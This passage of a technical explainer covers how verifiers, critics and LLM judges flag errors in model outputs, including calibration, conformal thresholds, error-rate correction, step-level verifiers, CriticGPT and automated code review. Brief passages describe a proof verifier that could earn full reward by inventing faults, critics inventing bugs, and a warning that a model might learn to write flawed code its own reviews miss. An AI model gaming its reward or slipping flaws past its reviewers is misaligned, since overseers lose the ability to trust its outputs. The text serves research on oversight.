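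*Temperature scaling*, a common way to recalibrate a classifier's own confidence, is a partial exception. It divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which can change how cases rank when there are three or more categories. For example, one case might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first has the higher top probability, but at a temperature of 0.5 the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second ranks higher. In practice this changes little. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on three image networks and found that calibration improved while the gap stayed much the same. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reorders the cases using new information.

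### When reviewers make mistakes

So far, every check has put the error right. Real clerks miss some errors and change some correct outputs to wrong ones. Chow's rule can allow for this if the cost of a check varies from case to case, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the answer is wrong *after* review. A check then costs $r + m\,h(x)$, and it is worthwhile when

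$$g - h(x) > \frac{r}{m}.$$

The choice now depends on the clerks' error rate as well as the model's. Accepting an output from the "high" band costs £8.42 on average. If clerks would leave 5% of these messages misfiled, a check costs £4.50 on average and is clearly better. If the messages are so confusing that clerks would leave 15% misfiled, a check costs £9.50, and the shop should accept the base model's output even though it is wrong one time in six.

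*Learning to defer* means training a system to make this comparison from a record of both the model's and the reviewers' decisions. The record also needs reference labels from another source, because a reviewer's decisions alone don't show which of them are wrong.

Reviewers' errors matter most when the base error rate is low. Suppose clerks fix 90% of the wrong outputs they receive but spoil 2% of the correct ones. At a base error rate of 5%, they leave 40 of the 400 flagged errors and create 19 new ones. Adding the 100 errors that the auditor missed gives a total of 159, down from 500. If the base error rate is 1% and clerks spoil 10% of the correct outputs they receive, they create 99 errors and leave 8, and the auditor misses another 20. The total is then 127, which is more than the 100 errors the base model made.

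### Thresholds with a guarantee

The shop may want a guarantee, for example that at most 1% of all outputs will be both wrong and accepted. *Conformal* methods can provide one by using labelled outputs on which neither model trained. Let $k(\tau)$ be the number of these that are wrong and accepted at threshold $\tau$. With $n$ labelled outputs and a limit of $\alpha$, the shop picks the most permissive threshold for which

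$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

The added 1 covers the case where the next output is an accepted error. With 1,000 labelled outputs and a limit of 1%, $k$ can be at most 9. At its current threshold, the auditor accepts about 10 errors per 1,000 outputs, so the shop would usually need a slightly stricter threshold.

The guarantee holds regardless of the auditor's quality, although a useless auditor would have to flag most outputs to meet the limit. But the method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the labelled outputs and the new one is equally likely. A random sample from the same stream of messages satisfies this assumption, but a sample from last spring may not. If the base error rate doubled to 10% and the auditor's recall stayed the same, about 2% of all outputs would be errors that the auditor accepted.

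The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of messages, so the shop could meet its 1% limit overall while accepting errors on 5% of the messages about furniture. And accepted errors that make up 1% of all outputs make up a larger share of the accepted ones, 1.2% in this example.

### Estimating the overall error rate

Checking only the flagged outputs underestimates the base model's error rate. The clerks find 400 errors, or 4% of the outputs, but not the 100 that the auditor missed. The share of outputs that the auditor flags, 13.5%, overestimates the error rate here. Rammouz and colleagues estimated accuracy by subtracting this share from one, which would give the base model an accuracy of 86.5% instead of 95%.

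There is a simple correction. If the base error rate is $\theta$, the auditor flags a share

$$p = \text{recall} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1-\theta),$$

where *specificity* is the share of correct outputs that the auditor does not flag, here 0.9. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.135 + 0.9 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.05.$$

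*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The shop must estimate the auditor's recall and specificity from labelled outputs, and any error in those estimates carries over into the corrected error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for this. Suppose the shop labels 1,000 random outputs, about 50 of which contain errors. Even with unlimited unlabelled outputs, the corrected estimate would be 5% with a margin of about 2.7 percentage points. Simply counting the errors among the 1,000 labelled outputs, without using the auditor, would give a margin of only 1.4 points.

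Lee and colleagues show that, for an auditor whose recall and specificity both equal $q$, the corrected estimate has lower variance than a plain count only if $q$ is at least 0.85 and the base error rate is close enough to one half. At a 5% base error rate, $q$ would have to be about 0.96. They also tested seven language-model judges on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

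### Adding verdicts to a labelled sample

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same labels differently. It starts with the share of unlabelled outputs that the auditor flags, then adds the average difference between error labels and flags in the labelled sample. With $a = 1$ for a flag and $e = 1$ for an error, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j - a_j).$$

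The shop's 1,000 labelled outputs contain about 50 errors and 135 flags, so the error rate is 8.5 points below the flag rate, and the estimate is again 13.5% − 8.5% = 5%. This estimate is more precise than a plain count of the labelled errors only if flags and errors mostly coincide. They don't here, so its variance is twice that of the plain count. The tuned version averages the two estimates, giving this one the weight that minimises the variance, about 0.28 here. With the best weight, the tuned version is never less precise than the plain count.

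The table gives the expected result of each method for the shop. The last column assumes that the base error rate has since risen to 10%, that the auditor's recall and specificity have not changed, and that the shop still uses its old labels.

| Method | Estimate at 5% errors | Margin (points) | Estimate at 10% errors, old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 13.5% | biased | 17% |
| Errors counted in the labelled sample | 5% | ±1.4 | 5% |
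| Corrected share flagged | 5% | ±2.7 | 10% |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 5% | ±1.9 | 8.5% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 5% | ±1.2 | 6.0% |

The corrected share is the least precise of the unbiased methods, but it is the only one that follows the change in the error rate. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, arguing that a judge's recall and specificity are more likely to stay constant than the base error rate. The tuned prediction-powered estimate is better when the labels are fresh, but when they are old, the choice depends on whether the new errors are as easy to detect as the old ones.

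Comparing two base models is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against estimating a judge's recall and specificity once and using them for both models. Suppose a second base model also has a 5% error rate, but its wordier answers raise the auditor's false-alarm rate from 10% to 13%. The auditor then flags 16.4% of the model's outputs, and correcting with the old false-alarm rate gives an error rate of 9.1%, nearly twice the true one. The correction divides the extra flags by recall + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here, so a weaker auditor would magnify the error further. One remedy is to estimate the rates separately for each model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* suggests something similar for different kinds of output.

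### How many labels an auditor can save

A manager might hope that a good auditor would make most of the labels unnecessary. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that it often can't. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between flags and errors. If the labelled outputs are a random sample and the method uses only flags and error labels, then no unbiased method can make $n$ labels worth more than

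$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Tuned prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when there are many unlabelled outputs. For the shop's auditor, $\rho^2$ is about 0.20, so using it with 1,000 labels gives at most the precision of 1,250 labels alone.

By the main theorem, $\rho^2$ is at most one half if a judge's verdicts agree with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the base model is right. The judge can then at best double the value of the labels. This limit applies to the shop's auditor, because its verdicts are right 89.5% of the time and the base model's outputs are right 95% of the time.

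The theorem can apply even to a much better auditor. Suppose the auditor catches all 500 errors and raises only 500 false alarms. Its verdicts are right on 95% of the outputs, the same as the base model, and 1,000 labels combined with those verdicts estimate the error rate as precisely as 1,900 labels alone. This auditor would be excellent for choosing which outputs to check, since the clerks would find every error by reading a tenth of the messages. But it saves fewer than half the labels needed to estimate the error rate, because the shop would still need labels to find out how many of the flags are false.

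An auditor can have high agreement with the reference labels without reducing the number of labels needed. If 5% of outputs are wrong, an auditor that flags 5% of outputs at random agrees with the labels 90.5% of the time and flags the same share as the true error rate. But its flags are unrelated to the errors, so it saves no labels. Uncorrected verdicts can also reverse a ranking of models, because judges underrate models that are more accurate than themselves. Suppose a judge answers 84% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two models with accuracies of 90% and 95% both get all of those questions right, along with some others. Marked against the judge's answers, the 90% model scores 94% and the 95% model scores 89%.

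In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, judges increased the value of the labels by a factor of less than two, often much less, except when they marked a far weaker model, Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts consistently helped, but the factor was still below two when the judged model was stronger than the judge. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem applies to newer ones whenever its conditions hold.

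The limit is looser for judges that are more accurate than the base model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the base model could make each label as useful as up to four labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues expect such judges where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where data is plentiful enough to train a specialised evaluator. An organisation with a long record of labelled errors may have enough data to train one, although it will already have paid for many labels.

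### Estimates with few or no reference labels

*Latent-class models* estimate the base error rate without any reference labels. They treat the correctness of each output as a hidden variable and infer it from repeated verdicts. Suppose the auditor is a language model that checks each output ten times, and its verdicts vary. If the verdicts are independent given whether the output is correct, the flag counts form two clusters, averaging one flag for correct outputs and eight for wrong ones. The sizes of the clusters give the base error rate, and their positions give the false-alarm rate and the recall. In theory, three verdicts per output are enough, provided the auditor flags wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

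The method fails if the auditor repeats its mistakes. In the extreme case, the auditor gives the same verdict all ten times, so 13.5% of the outputs get ten flags and the rest get none. A model that assumes independence will then estimate that the auditor's error rate is zero and the base error rate is 13.5%.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that real judges come close to this. They had seven language models judge 250 answers ten times each under three different prompts, for 52,500 judgements, and compared the results with human labels. If the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer is $\rho$, then $N$ verdicts carry as much information as

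$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the 150 easier answers, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More verdicts would hardly have helped, because the formula can never exceed $1/\rho$.

In all 42 combinations of seven models, three prompts and two sets of answers, the standard latent-class model's 95% interval for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted missed the true value. The model also underestimated the judge's total error rate every time. Zhang and Martinez proposed a model that also estimates the correlation, which requires at least five verdicts per answer. On the easier answers, its intervals contained the true value in 90% of cases, but they were about twelve times as wide as the standard model's, at 53 percentage points on average. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, even this model was badly biased.

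The results depended heavily on how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by recall + specificity − 1. When this score was above 0.8, the new model's estimate of the share of correct answers was off by 2.7 points on average. When it was below 0.2, the average error was 33.5 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. In seven combinations, all with prompts that left out the reference answer, the judge was no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. No method can detect this without labels, because the verdicts would fit equally well if all the right answers were wrong and all the wrong ones right.

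When the researchers supplied human labels for 10% of the answers, the average error in the overall estimate fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points in the 35 combinations where the judge did better than chance. They chose the labelled answers so that the proportion of correct ones nearly matched that of the whole set. A random sample would not match it as reliably, so the real gain would be smaller. The labels did not help identify individual wrong answers. In the same combinations, the AUROC on the unlabelled answers fell from 0.811 to 0.753.

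## Verifiers and critics for long answers

The shop's base model outputs one of three words, so labelling its errors only requires checking whether two words match. Proofs, programs and essays are harder to label. A correct proof can be worded in thousands of ways, so a mismatch with the reference proof is little evidence of an error, and one bad line can ruin an otherwise sound answer. Developers therefore need another way to label such answers. They may also want more than a score, because someone who learns that a 300-line program is probably wrong still has to find the mistake. An auditor that scores a whole answer, or each step of it, is called a *verifier*, and one that writes out what is wrong is called a *critic*.

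### Training an outcome verifier

When a mathematics problem has a numerical answer, a computer can compare the final numbers and ignore the working. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) relied on this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Their data was GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. They built an *outcome verifier* as follows:

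1. Train a language model on written solutions to the training problems. This is the base model.
2. Sample 100 new solutions to each training problem from it.
3. Label each solution correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, and wrong if it doesn't.
4. Train a second language model to predict this label from the problem and the solution.

This turns 7,500 reference answers into 750,000 labelled solutions. Many problems contribute both right and wrong solutions, so the verifier can't succeed just by recognising hard problems. The verifier makes a prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), which worked better than making one prediction at the end.

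At test time, the base model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system kept the one the verifier scored highest. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier.

The base model in this recipe has already trained on the problems it solves in step 2, which causes the leak that out-of-fold predictions prevent. Cobbe and colleagues trained it for only two passes through the data, because with more training its solutions became too similar. Stopping early probably also limited the leak.

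Developers can check programs by running tests instead of comparing final answers. But *Aletheia* (2026) points out that programs with suitable tests are scarce, even in curated collections of contest problems, and that automatically generated tests often cover too little of what a program should do. The paper studies verifiers that judge code without running it. With such a verifier, a developer needs tests only for the training cases.

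### Right answers from wrong arguments

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. Cancelling the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. An outcome label, which depends only on the final answer, marks the first solution as correct, so a verifier trained on such labels may learn to accept the method.

When solutions are labelled by their final answer, the share of "correct" solutions with faulty arguments depends on how often a bad argument reaches the right answer. Suppose 40 of every 100 solutions contain a faulty argument and the other 60 are sound and reach the right answer. If a tenth of the faulty ones also reach it, 64 solutions are labelled "correct" and 4 of those, about 6%, are faulty. On yes-or-no questions, half of the faulty ones might reach the right answer. Then 80 solutions are labelled "correct" and 20 of those, or 25%, are faulty.

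In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often solutions to GSM8K problems reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning. In the best earlier results, 14.0% of the solutions with a right final answer contained a reasoning error. They reduced that share to 3.4%, while the share of wrong final answers fell less, from 16.8% to 12.7%. To get the reasoning right, they needed either labels for individual steps or a verifier whose scores imitated such labels.

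Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a reference. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept incorrect proofs with obvious flaws.

### Labels for individual steps

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people mark each step of a solution as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect one. Their collection, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels. A *step-level verifier* trained on them gives each step $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being correct. The score of the whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

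$$s = \prod_t p_t.$$

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps at 0.95 each gives a score of 0.60, and twenty such steps give 0.36, so a longer solution scores lower even if each step looks just as sound. A reader can also use the individual probabilities to decide where to start looking for the mistake.

The researchers sampled many solutions to each of 500 competition problems and had a verifier trained on step labels choose one. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for a majority vote. The comparison between the two verifiers is imperfect because they were trained on different sets of solutions, but the one trained on step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

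Labels from people are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates labels instead. A language model continues the solution several times from the end of a given step, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the right final answer. If six out of eight do, the step is probably fine. But a strong model may repair a wrong step, which then gets a good label, and a weak model may fail after a correct step.

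*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well these methods work. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school to olympiad level. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one, and the auditor must find that step or report that there is none. The auditor's score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. The table also includes a verifier from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (January 2025).

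| Auditor | Source of its training labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd verifier (7 billion parameters) | Continuations | 31.5 |
| Qwen verifier (7 billion) | People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen verifier (72 billion) | Continuations, filtered by a judge | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o | None, prompt only | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | None, prompt only | 87.9 |

Filtering made a large difference to the automatic labels. The labels for the 72-billion-parameter verifier came only from solutions for which the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. The verifier still did worse than o1-mini, a general model that reasons at length before it answers but has no special training for this task. All these models are now old, so the scores show the relative strength of the methods rather than what current systems can do.

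*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches by training a step-level verifier to reason about each step in writing before judging it. The verifier was trained on 1% of the labels in PRM800K and outperformed ordinary step-level verifiers trained on all of them.

### Verifiers that reason before they score

The first outcome verifiers read a solution and output a number. A *reasoning verifier* writes an analysis before giving its verdict. It can redo a calculation or try a counterexample, and a developer can sample several analyses and average their scores. Writing an analysis takes much longer than producing a single number. The written reasons can also be wrong even when the verdict is right, and training on verdicts alone doesn't discourage this.

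Shao and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a verifier for mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a language model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

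The verifier receives a problem and a proof, but no reference solution. It describes any faults it finds and then gives a score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score is $s$, its reward in training is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

and this becomes zero if the response is not in the required format. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0.5 and only 0.5 for a score of 0 or 1.

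This reward doesn't depend on whether the faults the verifier reports are real. The verifier could miss the real gap in a proof, invent a different one, and still receive the full reward by giving the right score. A user who trusted the analysis would then change a part of the proof that was already correct.

### Checking the verifier's stated faults

Shao and colleagues dealt with this by auditing the auditor. Mathematicians read the verifier's analyses and scored them on the same three levels, according to whether the stated faults were real and justified the score. The researchers then trained a *meta-verifier* to predict these ratings, and multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

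$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Since the terms are multiplied, a correct score supported by an invented fault now earns nothing if the meta-verifier rates the analysis 0.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it. Some of the improvement could come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly but a mathematician would not. New ratings by mathematicians would show whether this happened, but the paper gives none for this comparison.

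The two models can also label new proofs without people. The verifier analyses each proof several times. The meta-verifier then checks each analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and confirms it if most of the checks agree with it. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs are discarded or sent to experts. Suppose one analysis gives a proof 0 and two give it 0.5. If the meta-verifier rejects the fault behind the 0 but accepts those behind the 0.5s, the proof gets no automatic label.

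This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The paper says quality checks showed good agreement with experts but gives no figures. The method is plausible because checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. But the meta-verifier examines only faults that the verifier has reported, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch an error that every analysis missed. A proof with such an error gets a label of 1. Repeating the analysis helps only if the repetitions fail on different proofs. In Zhang and Martinez's tests of other judges, ten repeated verdicts on the easier answers were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

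Using different models as checkers doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, faster models built for grading. The median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points, although the researchers picked that judge on the same data, which favours it. One of the cheaper models graded 84 answers wrongly with high confidence, and the median of the three language models gave the same wrong grade on 73 of them.

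The strongest evidence for the proof verifier is indirect. Shao and colleagues used it to train a model that writes proofs and checks its own work, and mathematicians graded the best results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. For the others, it could usually identify the real faults in its proofs. These results suggest the checks are informative on hard problems, but the sample is small, and the paper doesn't report how often an incorrect proof passes all 64.

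### Critics and inserted bugs

A critic's output is itself a long answer, so it is hard to label. To tell whether a code review is complete, a rater would have to know about every bug in the program. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, solved part of this problem by putting the bugs there themselves. They trained CriticGPT, a critic from OpenAI based on GPT-4, in four steps:

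1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and writes a description of it. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. Language models write several critiques of the edited program. The contractor rates each on whether it points out the inserted bug, whether it contains trivial complaints or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
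3. A *reward model* learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. The critic learns, by reinforcement learning, to write critiques that the reward model rates highly.

The description of the inserted bug serves as the reference judgement. Raters agreed much more about whether a critique had caught that bug than about whether the critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained only on unedited programs, which had no inserted bugs, did far worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that disagreement among the raters was the reason.

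An inserted bug makes recall easy to measure, since everyone knows which bug the critic should find. But a rater still has to judge the critic's other complaints one by one, because ChatGPT's original program may have contained real bugs too.

On programs with inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time. In a fairer test, on programs where an earlier rater had found a bug that ChatGPT made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors, who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues say the contractors lost mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the programming libraries, so better reviewers might have done better.

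Training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out kinds of error that contractors seldom inserted. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more serious than natural ones. Before the researchers added a search step, CriticGPT's reviews of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT, which was trained with more computing power.

### Catching more and inventing more

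The critics invented problems far more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high. They also found that critics that invented more bugs caught more real ones. Length partly explains this, because a critique with ten complaints is more likely than one with two to include both a real bug and an invented one.

To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

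$$\text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{number of complaints},$$

where the reward comes from the reward model and $\lambda$ is a constant. Suppose one critique makes two complaints and has a reward of 1.0, while another makes five and has a reward of 0.4. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. At $\lambda = 0.3$, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins. Raising $\lambda$ works much like lowering the threshold of an ordinary auditor. The paper doesn't recommend a value, since the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited the model's critiques ended up with fewer invented problems than the model alone.

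The critic also worked to some extent outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and the critique may have persuaded some reviewers.

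Critiques made no significant difference on difficult contest problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs passed all its tests, without running either. The researchers had sampled many programs to find such hard pairs but generated only one critique per program, and they suspect this imbalance explains the result.

They also trained a plain verifier to estimate whether a contractor had edited a program. In the 10% of cases where the verifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A low error score from a verifier is therefore weak evidence that a critic would find nothing.

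### Automated code review

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that OpenAI later built for everyday use. CriticGPT reviewed short, isolated pieces of code, but the new reviewer can search the whole code base and run programs, so it can check how a proposed change affects code elsewhere. In OpenAI's tests, this access let GPT-5 catch more critical bugs with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review helped further.

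The developers put precision before recall, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making only if

$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0,$$

where $p$ is the probability that it is correct, $S$ is the cost it saves if it is, $V$ is the cost of checking it, and $F$ is the additional harm of a false alarm. Rearranging gives a threshold:

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

If false alarms do no additional harm, this is Chow's rule, which compares the cost of a check with the cost of a missed error. Suppose a bug would cost £100, checking a comment costs £10 and a false alarm does another £15 of harm. The reviewer should comment if it estimates the probability of a bug at more than 22%. For a spelling mistake that would cost £8, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer should not comment even if it is certain. The post makes the same point about typing errors in a private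 notebook.

This balance doesn't suit a verifier used to train a code-writing model. According to Trębacz and colleagues, such a verifier should catch as many mistakes as possible, and some false alarms are acceptable because no programmer has to read them. It can also receive extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. OpenAI therefore treats verification during training and review in deployment as separate tasks.

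By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change inside the company. Programmers at OpenAI altered their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and 46% of those comments led to an alteration, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people.

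The 52.7% figure could understate or overstate the reviewer's precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment about a minor matter or change working code to satisfy a mistaken one. Judging the comments directly is hard even for experts. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says that experienced engineers struggled to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times she dismissed a comment on her own code, then discovered after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right.

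The usage figures also don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. OpenAI measured recall on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, which leaves out any that both had missed. On this test, the reviewer found more of the bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and the gap widened when the reviewer had less time to reason. The reviewer and the code writer use the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same bugs. Trębacz also warns that the model could learn to write flawed code that its own reviews don't catch, and that some programmers have begun to treat a clean review as proof that the code is safe.

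Anyone can now set up a basic version of such a reviewer using a model that hasn't been trained as a judge. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* provides a prompt for GPT-5.5 to review another engineer's change, focusing on issues such as correctness and security.

### What a critic must receive

The benefit of access to the whole code base fits a wider pattern. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what a judge received on seven public benchmarks. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The base model retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain the cost. A judge that received only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also received the passages, the same judge pointed to the price range in one of them.

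On a benchmark for checking claims against documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive judge without it, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much. Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, a judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source.

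An uninformed critic can make answers worse if the base model revises them automatically. In one experiment, a model's first attempts satisfied 84% of a set of instructions. After it revised them using feedback from a critic that had not seen the instructions, it satisfied only 70%. It satisfied 87% when simply asked to revise, and 90% when given an accurate list of the instructions it had missed. Withholding the entire task is an extreme test, but Kumar and colleagues found nearly as much harm when the critic saw the user's request without the detailed constraints. Many real critics have the same limitation, because the rules a base model must follow are often in a separate prompt.

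Before running the paper's experiments, the researchers, who work for the company Hosho, wrote down 37 predictions made up of 83 testable clauses. They report that 32 of the 81 clauses they tested held by the standard they had set. They base their advice on the measurements rather than on the theory behind the predictions.

### Judges with and without a reference answer

When a program can't compare answers, developers often use a language model to label errors. Without a reference answer, such a judge tends to give inflated and inconsistent ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, since most responses seem good when read in isolation.

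In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reference helps a judge decide if an answer is correct. They used questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and had three analysts label each of 1,200 answers from six models. They dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no verdict. Language models then graded the remaining answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written or corrected by a person.

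The table shows how well the judges agreed with the analysts after correcting for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The last three columns cover only the questions the judge got wrong when answering them itself.

| Judge | All: none | All: own | All: human | Judge was wrong: none | Judge was wrong: own | Judge was wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
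| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Without a human reference, the judges were of little use on questions they could not answer. An overall average can hide this, particularly if the judge can answer most of the questions. It matters for an audit because the cases a judge gets wrong will often be the ones the base model gets wrong. A self-written reference helped little on these questions because it usually contained the same mistake. With a human reference, even Yi, the weakest model in the table, agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did without one. The paper reports that the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B with good references also beat GPT-4o with model-written references.

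These figures probably overstate the value of the human references somewhat. The analysts had the same references when they made their labels, so a mistake in a reference could mislead both the analysts and the judge, and their shared error would count as agreement. The researchers checked each new reference at least twice, which should have kept such mistakes rare. The models are also old, and newer ones would answer more of the questions themselves. The weakness would then appear on harder questions, for which people also find it harder to write references.

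An earlier study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), similarly reports that models given a reference could judge answers accurately even when they had answered the question wrongly themselves, and showed no significant preference for their own answers.

A reference answer can make a judge less accurate when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries a correct reference summary alongside the original article, and the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. With the reference summary alone, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it achieved without either text. The judge may be treating harmless differences from the reference as errors. The reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

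### Grading essays

Essays are hard to grade because they have no final answer to compare, and many different essays can deserve the same mark. One remedy is to break the grading into small yes-or-no questions. For *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote a list of criteria for each professional task, and a judge model decides whether a response meets each one. On 101 tasks, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 had a chance-corrected agreement with experts of about 0.60, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.59. Claude Haiku 4.5 was lower, at 0.54. The best judges could therefore replace a second expert on this task, although the experts were far from unanimous.

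*GPBam* (2026) grades essays on German public law as a whole. Three judges from different developers each receive the case, the reference solution and the essay, and the median of their scores becomes the grade. To check the scale, the researchers also submit three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A sound judge should give the first a high score and the other two low scores. If the solution to the wrong case also scores well, the judge is rewarding legal style instead of legal analysis. Any developer who uses judges to label essays can run this check without new labels.

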